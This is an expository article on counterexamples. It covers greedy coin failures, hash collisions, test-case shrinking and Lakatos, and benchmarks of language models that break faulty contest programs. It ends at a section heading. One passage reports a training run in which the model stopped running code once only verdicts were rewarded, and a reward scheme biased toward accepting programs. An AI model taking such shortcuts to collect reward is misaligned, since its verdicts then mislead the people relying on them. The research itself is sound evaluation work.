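With r = 10 and M = 101, the string "ba" gives 1 × 10 + 0 = 10, and "ak" gives 0 × 10 + 10 = 10. An attacker who can read those constants in the code can submit these two strings, and the program will treat them as equal. For any other r from 0 to 100, the remainders differ. If the program chose r at random from these 101 values after receiving the input, the attack would work with probability 1/101.

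Real programs use longer strings and a much larger M. For two different strings of k letters, the difference between their hashes is a polynomial in r of degree at most k − 1. If M is prime and larger than the number of letters in the alphabet, at most k − 1 values of r make the difference zero, so a random base gives both strings the same hash with probability at most (k − 1)/M. For strings of 100,000 letters and an M of about a billion, this bound is about 0.01%.

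CodeHacker has a separate component for attacking fixed hashes. Shi and colleagues report that only about 0.4% of the programs used them and the component broke all of those programs. Xu and colleagues excluded problems that rely heavily on such methods, because breaking a hash often means searching for a collision with particular constants instead of finding a flaw in the program's logic. Both choices make sense, because the hacks correctly show that the submitted programs can fail but are poor evidence of whether a model understands the algorithm.

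A fresh random base doesn't protect a program whose M is too small for the task. Suppose a program has to count the distinct strings among 200,000 random ones, and M is about a billion. There are about 20 billion pairs of strings, and each pair has roughly a one-in-a-billion chance of sharing a hash. That gives about 20 false matches on average, whatever the base, so the count will be wrong on almost every run. This input is a counterexample to the randomised method itself, at least with that M, and the attacker doesn't need to know the seed.

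## Why one claim can have many counterexamples

One counterexample is enough to refute a claim, but most false claims have more than one. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, the greedy method uses too many coins for 6, 10, 14 and every fourth amount after that. A grader who compared submissions only with the amount 6 would wrongly reject 10.

### Every amount that breaks the greedy method

Dividing the amount by 4 gives a quotient q and a remainder r, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3. The greedy method takes q coins worth 4 each and still has to pay r.

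| r | Coins the greedy method uses | Fewest coins possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | q | q |
| 1 | q + 1 | q + 1 |
| 2 | q + 2 | q + 1, or 2 if q = 0 |
| 3 | q + 1 | q + 1 |

With coins worth 1, 3 and 4, the greedy method takes as many 4s as it can, then makes up the remainder. Since q coins are worth at most 4q, any larger amount needs at least q + 1 coins. The greedy method achieves this minimum when the remainder is 0, 1 or 3. When the remainder is 2, it adds two 1s and uses one coin more than the minimum. If it has taken at least one 4, replacing 4+1+1 with 3+3 saves a coin. Otherwise the amount is 2, and 1+1 is the best choice.

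The method therefore fails only on 6, 10, 14 and so on. These include 24 of the first 100 amounts, 2,499 amounts under the contest's limit of 10,000, and infinitely many in all.

Other sets of coins have their own lists of failures. Kozen and Zaks point out that with coins of 1, k and k + 1, the greedy method fails on the amount 2k whenever k is more than 2. When k is 100, for instance, it pays 200 with one 101 and ninety-nine 1s instead of two 100s. This pattern alone gives 4,998 counterexamples within the contest's limits. In another of their patterns, with coins of 1, k and 2k − 2, the smallest amount on which the method fails is again 2k.

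| Coins | Amounts from 1 to 100 on which the greedy method fails |
|---|---|
| 1, 5, 10, 25, 50, 100 | none |
| 1, 50, 98 | 1 (the amount 100) |
| 1, 3, 4 | 24 |
| 1, 4, 5 | 37 |

### A program that fails on one string

Some programs have far fewer counterexamples. Zaoly (2023), in *What if “landmine codes” occur in hackable Codeforces contests?*, describes a program that reads ten-letter strings and counts how many letters of each differ from "codeforces". Its author added a line to the otherwise correct program that prints −1 and stops if the string is "xxxxxxxxxx", when the right answer is 10. Only this one of the 26^10 (about 141 trillion) strings of ten lowercase letters triggers the fault.

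Another user hacked the program with exactly that string. Zaoly suspected that one person owned both accounts and had planted the fault to collect the 100 points for a successful hack. Sinha and colleagues found planted triggers in 21 of the 345 programs left after they removed those that random inputs could break.

A computer trying a million random strings a second would have about one chance in 2.4 million of finding this trigger in a minute, but a person who reads the code can find it in seconds. So the share of inputs that break a program is a poor guide to how hard it is to find such an input.

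Even this program has more than one counterexample if we count whole inputs, because each input is a list of strings and any legal list that includes "xxxxxxxxxx" makes it fail.

### Faults as conditions

Most faults lie between these extremes. A fault usually affects the output only under some condition, such as a number being negative or a list being out of order. Every allowed input that meets the condition and gets a wrong output as a result is a counterexample. An honest programming mistake is unlikely to create a condition as narrow as "the string is xxxxxxxxxx". It more typically creates one like "the number is negative", which many inputs meet.

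Meine van der Meulen's thesis includes a study, written with two colleagues, that counted the inputs on which incorrect programs failed. The programs came from an online judge run by the University of Valladolid. One problem gave a velocity from −100 to 100 and a time from 0 to 200, and asked for a displacement. There are only 40,401 such pairs, so the researchers ran each program on all of them. Of 2,529 first attempts, 189 failed on the same 49.5% of the pairs. The programmers had apparently followed a version of the problem that asked for a distance, which is never negative.

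The condition here is a negative velocity, which 20,100 of the pairs meet. In 100 of those, the time is 0, so the displacement is 0 whatever the velocity's sign. The other 20,000, or 49.5% of all the pairs, are counterexamples.

The 2,529 programs fell into 50 groups, each with its own pattern of failure. In many of the rarer patterns, the failing inputs were scattered. Van der Meulen concludes that the assumption behind some testing strategies, that failures cluster, is probably false. The greedy coin program's failures are also scattered, since no two failing amounts are consecutive when the coins are 1, 3 and 4.

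Another problem on the site uses a sequence that halves a number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1, until it reaches 1. The program receives two numbers and must find the longest such sequence that starts between them. The most common mistake was to assume that the first number is the smaller one, which fails on about half of all pairs. Of 6,151 first attempts that were right on some test inputs and wrong on others, 5,901 failed on more than a tenth of the inputs. Programs that have already passed a contest's tests would be much harder to break, because the tests filter out programs that fail on many inputs.

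### Why graders can't use a stored answer

Graders can use an answer key for most exam questions, but not for counterexamples, because a false claim can have many correct ones. Suppose the key for the greedy program contains coins of 1, 3 and 4 with the amount 6. A proposer who keeps the same coins and picks one of the 2,499 failing amounts at random has one chance in 2,499 of matching the key, although every choice is correct. A longer key would help a little, but nobody can list every failing combination of coins and amounts.

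Graders therefore have to run the target program on each proposed input. Shi and colleagues define a successful hack by the verdict it causes, so it doesn't matter whether anyone has submitted that input before.

A large collection of past hacks can't replace running the code. The Codehacks dataset of Hort and Moonen contains 288,617 successful hacks for 5,578 problems, or about 52 per problem. The hacks for a problem may have broken dozens of different programs, so 52 is not the number of counterexamples for each faulty program. The dataset includes the source code of only 2,196 broken submissions.

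Matching a proposal against these hacks could wrongly reject a new input that breaks the program, because it isn't in the collection, and wrongly accept an input that had broken only somebody else's program. For example, coins of 1, 3 and 4 with the amount 6 break the greedy program, but not a dynamic program whose only fault is that its table is too small for amounts above 5,000.

The collection also leaves out many long inputs. Codeforces shortens these in the data it provides, so Hort and Moonen had to discard 104,765 of the 393,382 successful hacks they found, more than a quarter. Hacks that make a program exceed the time limit are probably underrepresented, because they often need very long inputs.

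### How many random inputs it takes

The failure rate p of a program is the share of allowed inputs on which it fails, under a stated way of drawing them. If a tester draws n inputs independently, each one misses the fault with probability 1 − p, and they all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^n.

With coins of 1, 3 and 4 and every amount from 1 to 100 equally likely, p is 0.24. The table compares this with a fault that affects one input in 1,000.

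| Random inputs | All miss if p = 0.24 | All miss if p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.4% | 99.0% |
| 100 | about one in 800 billion | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | practically never | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | practically never | 0.005% |

To have a 99% chance of finding a counterexample, the tester needs 17 inputs in the first case and 4,603 in the second.

Faulty programs in real collections fail at widely different rates. *Fuzz Testing Projects in Massive Courses* (Sridhara, Hou and colleagues, 2016) studied programs that students at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote to simulate a dice game. The researchers ran every saved version on the same 1,000 random games, and 22,375 versions were wrong on at least one. The first game exposed 71.6% of these and the first 100 exposed 92.7%, which left about 1,600 undetected. If every faulty version had failed on 71.6% of games, ten games would probably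 have exposed them all.

A mistake can be common among programmers and still affect very few inputs. Many of the survivors, for example, had the same mistake. One rule used the tens digit of a score, and 1,171 versions got this digit wrong for numbers above 100. Scores that high were so rare when the rule applied that no random game tested the case until the 546th.

The failure rate also depends on how the tester chooses the inputs. The greedy program never fails on American coins, however many amounts the tester tries. If the tester picks uniformly at random from the four sets of coins in the earlier table, and then from the amounts 1 to 100, the program fails 15.5% of the time.

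Van der Meulen and colleagues tested the programs for the halving-and-tripling problem on pairs of numbers from 1 to 50, and they acknowledge that this can't reveal numerical overflow. The problem allows any number below a million. The sequence that starts at 113,383 reaches 2,482,111,348, which doesn't fit in an ordinary signed 32-bit variable. If a program uses such variables, any range that includes 113,383 can make it fail. About 20% of pairs drawn uniformly at random from the full range enclose that number.

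Whether a program fails can even depend on how the tester divides the inputs into files. In the velocity problem, 90 programs read only the first line. They failed on 99.9% of the pairs because the researchers had put all the pairs in one file. If each pair had been in its own file, these programs would have passed every test.

The best way to draw test inputs depends on the fault. The blog Shape of Code reports an experiment with programs that take points as input. When both coordinates came from a distribution that peaks at 0, the failure rate was 3.9 times as high as with evenly spread coordinates. The blog attributes the increase to the coding mistakes in those programs and notes that other mistakes could produce a different pattern.

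Deliberately chosen inputs usually catch more faulty programs than random ones, though the difference can be modest. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, tested 26,682 programs that the contest site AtCoder had rejected, excluding those rejected only for being too slow. The official tests caught 93.6% of them. With at most 50 inputs per problem, randomly generated tests caught about 83%, while tests designed by AI coding agents caught 91.9% to 93.2%.

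### Shrinking a counterexample

All valid counterexamples refute the claim, but some are more useful than others. Anyone can check the amount 6 by hand, while an input of 200,000 numbers may be little help in finding the cause of a failure. Trail of Bits' *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About Test-Case Reduction* (2019) adds that simple cases make it easier to recognise later reports of the same bug.

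Programmers can simplify a failing input automatically, a process called shrinking. QuickCheck, a Haskell testing tool that Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced in 2000, tests a claim on random inputs. When an input fails, current versions try simpler variants of it. If a variant also fails, the tool repeats the process from that variant, and it stops when none of the variants it tries fail.

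David MacIver (2019), who developed the Python testing library Hypothesis, traces this approach to delta debugging, a method by Ralf Hildebrandt and Andreas Zeller. Delta debugging removes parts of a failing input until the result is one-minimal, meaning that removing any single remaining part makes the failure disappear. Suppose the greedy program fails on coins of 1, 3, 4, 20 and 50 with the amount 6. The program still fails without the 50 and the 20. Removing the 3 or the 4 makes the greedy answer correct, and removing the 1 makes the input illegal, so the process stops at 1, 3 and 4.

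A one-minimal input isn't always the smallest. With coins of 1, 3, 4 and 5, the greedy method pays 7 as 5+1+1, although 4+3 uses fewer coins. Removing any one coin from the set makes the failure disappear or the input illegal, and the greedy method is right for every smaller amount. A shrinking tool that changes one thing at a time would stop there. To reach the simpler example, with coins of 1, 3 and 4 and an amount of 6, it would have to remove the 5 and lower the amount in the same step.

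The result also depends on which steps the tool can take. Suppose a tool starts from coins of 1, 3 and 4 with the amount 98, and can only halve the amount or subtract 1. The greedy method is right for both 49 and 97, so the tool stops at 98.

A lemma of Kozen and Zaks provides a better step. Take an optimal payment of a failing amount x and remove one of its coins, c. If greedy(x) ≤ greedy(x − c) + 1, the amount x − c fails too, because

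best(x − c) = best(x) − 1 < greedy(x) − 1 ≤ greedy(x − c).

An optimal payment of 98 uses twenty-three 4s and two 3s. Removing the 4s one at a time gives 94, 90 and so on down to 6, and each of these amounts is a counterexample.

General-purpose tools have no such lemma for each new claim. MacIver (2020) discusses the claim that a short calculation on three integers never gives a result ending in 09. Hypothesis refutes the claim, but different runs end with different counterexamples: (5, 6, 5), (0, 4, 0) or (−114, −114, −26354). By the tool's own rules, (0, 4, 0) is probably the simplest, but Hypothesis can't reliably reduce the others to it. MacIver first thought of improving the tool, but concluded that he couldn't.

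Shrinking can also turn a legal input into an illegal one. If a tool removes the coin worth 1, the greedy program may crash, and the tool may report the crash as a simpler counterexample. Running the validator after each step prevents this. The tool Hypothesis instead simplifies the random choices that produced the input, then runs the generator again. *Test-case reduction via test-case generation* (MacIver and Donaldson, 2020) calls this internal reduction. If the generator always includes a coin worth 1, every shrunken input will have one too.

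### Different faults and different kinds of fault

Ten counterexamples may all expose the same fault. Suppose a coin program is greedy and also assumes that the input lists the coins in increasing order, which the problem doesn't promise, so it starts with the last coin. Given coins "1 3 4", it fails on 6, 10, 14 and so on because it is greedy. Given coins "5 1" and the amount 10, it pays with ten 1s because the coins aren't in increasing order. Someone who sees only failures of the first kind might fix the greedy method and miss the ordering mistake. Testing a hundred more amounts with sorted coins wouldn't reveal that mistake, so one counterexample with unsorted coins would be more useful to that programmer.

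Sridhara and colleagues assumed that two versions of the students' programs had the same errors if their outputs matched on all 1,000 games. This gave 1,235 distinct errors, and the ten most common accounted for 41% of the faulty versions. A teacher could help many students with one counterexample for each common error. Contest judges also benefit from such overlap. Xie and colleagues needed only 188 different inputs to confirm faults in 589 programs that AtCoder had accepted.

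Some counterexamples break a program even though its method is correct. In the sequence problem, the range that contains only 113,383 can break a program whose variables are too small, but the same code with 64-bit variables would pass. The amount 6 refutes the greedy method itself, so it is a counterexample to every program that uses that method.

### Lakatos on local and global counterexamples

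Sinha and colleagues cite the philosopher Imre Lakatos for the point that a claim can have many valid counterexamples. In *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), Lakatos also distinguished global counterexamples, which refute the claim itself, from local counterexamples, which refute a step in the argument for a claim that may still be true.

His main example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which says that the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. One proof removes a face, flattens the rest into a network, divides it into triangles, and takes the triangles away one at a time. It assumes that taking away a triangle never changes the total. But if the triangle is in the middle of the network, a face disappears while all the edges and corners remain, so the total falls by 1. This is a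 local counterexample, because the formula still holds for the cube. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it is a global counterexample, since 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

The coin claim has local counterexamples too. Someone might defend the greedy method by arguing that every payment with the fewest coins includes the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 2 and 3, the amount 4 refutes this argument, because 2+2 uses as few coins as 3+1. The greedy method is still optimal for every amount with these coins, so only the argument needs repair. A judge who only compares the program's final output with the right answer will find global counterexamples but miss local ones like this.

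Lakatos described several ways to save a claim from a global counterexample. Defenders of Euler's formula could declare that a hollow cube isn't the kind of solid they meant, or restrict the formula to convex solids, which have no dents, holes or hollows. Lakatos preferred to find the step of the proof that the counterexample breaks and make it a condition of the claim. The hollow cube can't be flattened after one face is removed, so the improved claim covers only solids that can be flattened this way. The condition explains why the formula holds, instead of just excluding the known exceptions.

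Defenders of the greedy method have the same options. They can restrict the claim to American coins, which makes it true but leaves out other currencies. Restricting it to "coins for which the greedy method works" makes it true by definition. Suzuki and Miyashiro (2021), in *Characterization of canonical systems with six types of coins*, give a more useful condition, which they call a classic result. Suppose the greedy method is optimal for a set of coins whose largest is b, and someone adds a larger coin d. Let m be d/b, rounded up. The method remains optimal for every amount if and only if it pays m × b with at most m coins.

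For example, the greedy method is always optimal with coins of 1 and 3. Adding a 4 or a 5 gives m = 2. With the 4, the greedy method pays 6 with three coins instead of two, so the new set fails. With the 5, it pays 6 as 5+1, so the new set works for every amount. One run is enough in each case because the theorem covers the other amounts.

The theorem doesn't apply if the smaller set already fails, and adding a coin can sometimes repair such a set. With coins of 1, 2, 4 and 5, the greedy method gives 5+2+1 for 8, although 4+4 uses fewer coins. Adding a coin worth 8 fixes this and every other failure.

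A contest competitor can't make a wrong program correct by narrowing the claim, because the problem statement sets the conditions. If the judges changed the statement to allow only American coins, the same greedy program would become correct, and the validator would reject every input on which it used to fail.

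## How well language models find counterexamples

A system's hack success rate is the share of faulty programs for which it produces a confirmed counterexample. In February 2025, the best language model in a published test had a rate of about 9%. In October 2026, the best model in another test reached 82%.

Models improved a great deal between the two tests, but the tests also differed. Each research group chose its own faulty programs and set its own rules about tools and repeated attempts, so scores from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 65% on one benchmark and 25% on another.

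### REFUTE

The 9% comes from REFUTE, a benchmark that Sinha and colleagues built from wrong submissions to recent Codeforces problems. They dropped the 58 programs that random inputs had broken and the 21 with planted triggers, which left 324. Xu and colleagues later counted only 42 covert errors among these, meaning wrong programs that the official tests had not caught.

Each model read the problem statement and the faulty program, then wrote code to generate a counterexample. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, found counterexamples for only about 9% of the programs, even when it could run code and revise its attempts. On the programs that human hackers had broken, the success rate was about 4%. Random search did no better, largely because the models' own slow solutions were often wrong.

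Sinha and colleagues contrasted the 9% with an estimate that o3-mini could solve 48.7% of the same problems. They calculated this figure from ratings, without asking the model to solve the problems. Codeforces rates competitors and problems on the same scale, much as chess federations rate players. If a model has rating R and a problem has rating D, the standard formula gives the chance of solving it as

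1 / (1 + 10^((D − R)/400)).

A model rated 2,000 has an even chance of solving a problem rated 2,000 and a 1 in 11 chance of solving one rated 2,400. The estimate is the average of these chances over all the problems.

A contest rating summarises results on other problems, and a model may be unusually good or bad at the ones in this set. Competitors can also resubmit after a wrong answer, so the rating may overstate what a model can do in one attempt.

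The filtering also affects the comparison, because it removed the programs that were easiest to break but not the problems that were easiest to solve. Even if the 58 programs had stayed and o3-mini had broken every one, it would have scored about 23%, less than half the solving estimate. The gap is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

### CodeHacker and the value of reasoning

A year later, Shi and colleagues tested newer models in their CodeHacker system. The models attacked programs that passed the CodeContests+ tests but failed the official ones. A model could run the program on small inputs, do calculations in Python, and take up to five turns to refine an attack.

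Some of the models can answer with or without reasoning, which here means first writing out a long series of intermediate steps. The table gives these models' hack success rates.

| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.83% | 23.76% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 38.37% | 20.06% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.64% | 10.00% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that hacking is a reasoning task. Their evidence is good because each row compares the same model with and without reasoning. However, reasoning also uses much more computation per attempt, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

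The rest of the system mattered less. With GPT-5-Mini, the full version broke 51.4% of the programs, compared with 46.6% without the chance to refine an attack and 49.9% without the component that runs the target to test suspicions. DeepSeek's successful attacks took 1.24 turns on average, so most worked the first time.

### UOJ-Bench

Xu and colleagues published UOJ-Bench in June 2026. Its harder set contains the 1,046 programs with covert errors, at most ten per problem. The easier set has 479 programs that scored at least 60 out of 100 but failed some of the standard tests. Models had one attempt per program and couldn't run code.

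| Model | Easier set | Covert errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 61.38% | 44.17% |
| GPT-5 | 51.77% | 38.15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.29% | 25.43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.11% | 20.17% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.11% | 8.99% |

According to the paper's summary, even the strongest models miss more than half of the covert errors. That is true of the models in the main comparison, but not of GPT-5.2, which the appendix adds. Its results for each type of failure show that it succeeded on a total of 613 of the 1,046 programs, or 59%.

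Claude Opus 4.5 probably scored low because it wasn't using extended reasoning. It wrote about 1,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) per program, compared with 20,900 for Gemini. When Deng and colleagues later tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the same programs, it wrote about 54,000 tokens per program and broke 67% of the programs. Claude Opus 4.8 is also a newer model, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

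Repeated attempts helped a lot. Xu and colleagues picked 100 of the programs with covert errors and gave Gemini up to 100 independent attempts at each. It broke 93 of them. The failures were concentrated in a few very difficult programs. If every program had had the same 44% chance of breaking on each attempt, 20 attempts would almost certainly have been enough to break them all.

All 100 attempts failed to break one faulty program, which simplifies a network by merging its links. The program keeps only the remainders of its numbers after division by 998,244,353, and later divides by one of these remainders. It doesn't handle the case where that remainder is 0, which makes the division impossible. Triggering the fault requires a network designed to make that remainder 0, because a network chosen without this aim is very unlikely to do so.

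The 93 successes also depend on the judge, which checks every input and counts a program as broken if any of the 100 attempts works. A programmer without a reference solution would have 100 proposed inputs and no certain way to tell which ones expose a fault.

Xu and colleagues estimate that heavy repeated sampling costs about a dollar per program. UOJ receives roughly 100,000 submissions a year, so using it on every one would cost about $100,000, compared with less than $500 for ordinary judging.

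### New faults in accepted programs

The targets in these tests were all known to be faulty. Xu and colleagues also had models search for inputs that broke 5,060 UOJ programs with full marks and no known fault. With repeated attempts, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, broke more than 10% of them. The researchers submitted some of the inputs to the live site, and some of the affected students read them and fixed their programs.

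The researchers took more programs from problems with many past hacks, so the 10% isn't an estimate for the whole site. With ten attempts per program, GPT-OSS-120B broke 269 of the 5,060 (5.3%). In a separate sample drawn uniformly from accepted programs, it broke 200 of 4,854 (4.1%).

Xie and colleagues audited another site, AtCoder, without showing the models the programs being tested. For each problem, five coding agents (language models that can write and run code over many steps) received the problem statement and one correct solution. The agents wrote up to 50 test inputs per problem, and the researchers ran these on 20,375 accepted C++ programs for 106 problems.

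A program counted as faulty only if its output differed from the answer shared by eight accepted solutions on an input that a validator had approved. For the agent based on OpenAI's Codex, this test flagged 729 programs with repeatable failures. The researchers then compared the expected outputs with those of up to 80 other accepted programs per problem. In 125 cases, most of those programs gave the same output as the flagged one, so the researchers withdrew the flag. All but two of these cases came from a single problem. Another 15 failures were only rounding differences, which left 589 confirmed faulty programs, or 2.9% of the sample.

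Together, the five agents exposed 906 faulty programs. The validators ruled out another 1,094 programs that had failed only on illegal inputs. Human reviewers checked 203 of the findings and overturned none.

These figures are minimums, since the agents may have missed faults and the audit didn't count programs that were merely slow. They also don't describe AtCoder as a whole, because Xie and colleagues took the first 200 accepted C++ programs for each problem, and these may differ from later ones.

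The agents could have seen the AtCoder problems during training, so the researchers ran a second test on 41 Codeforces problems published after one agent's training data ended. The targets were 63 faulty programs that language models had written and that passed the sample tests. With 50 inputs per problem, the agent's tests caught 95% of them, compared with 81% for tests made by the CodeContests+ method. But the 63 included only programs that at least one of the compared methods had exposed, so the results can be used to compare the methods but not to estimate what share of all faults either one missed.

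An agent writes its tests once per problem and can use them on every submission, which takes much less work than searching for a counterexample to each program separately. But these tests can't target a mistake peculiar to one program.

### Training a model to find counterexamples

Deng and colleagues trained a model called Arbiter for this task. They started with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, and trained it on 20,000 programs, of which 15% were correct. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Arbiter could run its own tests but was not told whether a program was faulty.

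For a faulty program, it could earn the following rewards.

| Achievement | Reward |
|---|---|
| It rejects the program | 0.05 |
| Its generator runs | 0.05 |
| The generated input is allowed | 0.10 |
| The input breaks the program | 0.75 |
| It names the right type of failure | 0.05 |

Arbiter earned the full 1.00 for accepting a correct program and a bonus of 0.10 for breaking a program that had passed the official tests.

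In the trial run that rewarded only the right verdict, the share of attempts in which the model ran no code rose from 45% to more than 70%, which shows why the counterexample carries so much weight.

The final scheme has its own bias toward accepting a program when Arbiter suspects a fault but can't find an input that exposes it. Rejecting the program earns at most 0.20 if the suspicion is right, while accepting it earns 1.00 if the suspicion is wrong. If rejecting a correct program earns nothing, accepting earns more on average whenever the chance that the program is correct is above one in six.

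Deng and colleagues tried a penalty of 0.5 for each faulty program that the model accepted. On the harder USACO problems, 81% of the programs it accepted were then correct, up from 78%. But it accepted only 63% of the correct programs, down from 77%, so they left the penalty out.

The test used 2,125 faulty programs, made up of both sets from UOJ-Bench and 600 programs from USACO Judge. The original model found counterexamples for 16.10% of the programs without tools and 40.61% when it could run code. Arbiter, the trained model, found counterexamples for 62.67%. On covert errors, training raised the rate from 31% to 51%. Arbiter proposed counterexamples for more of the faulty programs than the original model did, and a larger share of its proposals were correct.

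GPT-5.5 did best in the comparison, breaking 81.51% of the programs in one attempt without tools. It scored 77.01% on covert errors. That score can fairly be compared with Gemini's 44.17% because Deng and colleagues used the same 1,046 programs and judging software as Xu and colleagues. GPT-OSS-120B scored 20.07% in one study and 20.17% in the other.

Arbiter is weaker than GPT-5.5 but far cheaper. Its output text costs about $0.0045 per program, compared with $0.29 for GPT-5.5. Running Arbiter once on each of UOJ's 100,000 yearly submissions would cost about $450, not counting the input text or the machines that run its tests. That is close to the cost of ordinary judging, though Arbiter would miss about half of the covert errors.

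Tools helped more in some studies than in others, probably because only some let the model design its own experiments. Xu and colleagues let GPT-OSS-120B retry up to ten times after seeing the target program's output, and it did no better than with ten separate attempts. In contrast, running code more than doubled the success rate of Arbiter's starting model. Xie and colleagues found that tests from DeepSeek V4 Pro caught 90% of a group of faulty programs when it worked as an agent and 67% when it answered in one step. In these last two systems, the model could write a brute-force solution or time the program, instead of only learning that an attack had failed.

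Other researchers have changed the task. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, first train a model to write tests that agree with a reference solution, then train it on tests that expose a solver's current mistakes. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) requires the model to predict the correct output as well as find the input. To break the greedy coin program, the model would have to submit coins of 1, 3 and 4, the amount 6, and the correct answer, 2. A model that found this input but miscounted the coins would fail this task but succeed on UOJ-Bench.

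### Recognising correct programs

A system that rejected every program would give the right verdict on all of UOJ-Bench's hacking tasks, because every target program is faulty. The hack success rate is harder to inflate, but it doesn't measure how often a system calls a correct program faulty.

Deng and colleagues built USACO Judge partly for this reason. It contains 900 programs written by language models and human competitors, and the official tests accept a third of them. On the 630 programs for harder problems, the untrained model with tools gave the right verdict 65% of the time, slightly less often than it would have by rejecting every program. Arbiter gave the right verdict 84.5% of the time.

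The table shows how differently models can do at the two halves of the task on these 630 programs.

| Model | Faulty programs broken | Correct programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with tools | 46% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash with tools | 65% | 86% |
| Arbiter | 79% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 80% |

Claude Opus 4.8 found counterexamples for far more faulty programs than DeepSeek V4 Flash did, but it wrongly rejected about a third of the correct programs. A benchmark made only of faulty programs would not have revealed these wrong rejections.

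False alarms matter most when nearly all the programs are correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 programs are faulty, and Arbiter makes errors at the same rates as on these harder problems. It would reject about 47 of the faulty programs and 310 of the correct ones, so nearly nine in ten of its rejections would be wrong. Asking for a confirmed counterexample prevents these false alarms, because a correct program doesn't have one.

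No such check exists for an "accepted" verdict. In one case, Arbiter examined a program that tracks the largest total in any square window of a grid as its numbers increase. It compared the program with brute force on 100,000 random cases and found no difference. It also worked out that each change affects at most 625 windows, explained why the program never needs to recheck the others, and timed the program at 0.088 seconds on a large input.

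The explanation is stronger evidence than the random cases because it covers inputs that Arbiter never tried, but the judge can't confirm it by running it. Gemini failed to break seven programs in 100 attempts, even though people had already broken all of them, so a long unsuccessful search doesn't prove that a program is correct.

### Counterexamples and explanations

Three competitive programmers assessed 400 of Arbiter's explanations and rated 332 correct, 65 incorrect and three too vague to be useful. Of the correct explanations, 169 were about programs the judge had accepted, and 163 identified a bug.

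In 134 of those 163 explanations, Arbiter pointed to the code responsible, and in 88 of those 134 it also described how the code should behave. But 12 explanations only reported the symptom. In one of these, Arbiter found an input with two equally likely positions, and the program assigned a probability of 3/4 to each instead of 1/2. This was a valid counterexample, since the probabilities can't add up to 3/2, but Arbiter could only speculate about the cause.

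Arbiter's counterexamples worked much more often when its explanation was correct, but part of that difference comes from how the auditors labeled the explanations. If Arbiter claimed a bug in an officially accepted program, they counted the explanation as incorrect unless a confirmed counterexample supported it. This rule accounts for 37 of the 65 incorrect explanations. The audit therefore probably overstates how well a working counterexample predicts a correct explanation.

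Models can also fix a fault that they can't expose. Xu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro 216 programs with covert errors to break and, separately, to repair. It did both for 62 programs, broke another 37 without repairing them, and repaired another 42 without breaking them. Xu and colleagues suggest that it sometimes recognises a familiar mistake and applies the usual correction. For example, it may add m to a − b before taking the remainder modulo m, but fail to construct an input on which a is smaller than b.

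An explanation seems more useful than a counterexample for repairing programs. Deng and colleagues had two models revise faulty programs with different kinds of feedback from Arbiter. A verdict with an explanation led to better scores than a verdict with a generator in 10 of 12 comparisons. Adding the generator to the explanation did not consistently improve scores.

### Is refuting harder than solving?

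In October 2026, *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* still cited REFUTE as evidence of a large gap between models' ability to solve problems and their ability to find counterexamples. UOJ-Bench allows a better comparison because Xu and colleagues measured both skills directly, with one attempt at each task. The table shows the share of problems that two models solved and the share of programs with covert errors for which they found counterexamples.

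| Difficulty of the problem | Gemini 3 Pro: solved | Gemini 3 Pro: broke | GPT-5.2: solved | GPT-5.2: broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94% | 88% | 89% | 88% |
| Medium | 80% | 63% | 77% | 76% |
| Hard | 47% | 45% | 51% | 56% |
| Hardest | 19% | 31% | 27% | 51% |

On the easy and medium problems, Gemini was better at solving problems than at breaking programs, while GPT-5.2 was about equally good at both. On the hardest problems, which are comparable to the last problem of an International Olympiad in Informatics, both models broke more programs than they solved problems.

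Some problems have more faulty programs in the collection than others, so it also helps to compare solving and breaking rates across programs. Gemini broke 59.72% of the programs for problems it had solved and 29.70% of the others. Its overall rate was 44.17%, so about 48% of the programs must have been for problems it had solved. By the same calculation, GPT-OSS-120B had solved the problems for 19% of the programs, and it broke 20% of them overall. Neither model shows a gap between solving and breaking close to the one in REFUTE.

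The results for individual problems also show that solving a problem helps a model break other people's solutions, but isn't necessary. A solution has to work on every allowed input, while breaking a program only requires finding one mistake and an input that triggers it. An easy problem may have a routine solution even when the mistake left in a program is obscure. On a very hard problem, a model may find a variable that is too small without being able to solve the problem.

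The comparison may even be biased towards solving. Xu and colleagues found that models solved fewer of the recent hard problems than of the older ones, which suggests that they had memorised some published solutions. Their success at breaking programs stayed about the same over time. Memorisation is less likely to help with breaking programs, because the site doesn't publish its hidden tests or the inputs that users submit as hacks.

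REFUTE's result may still have been right about the models of early 2025. Developers had trained models heavily to solve contest problems, and probably much less to break programs. Arbiter's rise from 40.61% to 62.67% shows how much training to break programs can help, so REFUTE's result may reflect a lack of such training more than a difference in difficulty between the two tasks.

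## Mathematical claims: which counterexamples a program can check

Like a hack, a counterexample x to a mathematical conjecture must meet the claim's conditions, H, and lack the property, P. There is no target program to run, so automatic checking depends on whether a program can determine if H(x) and P(x) hold.

### When arithmetic is enough

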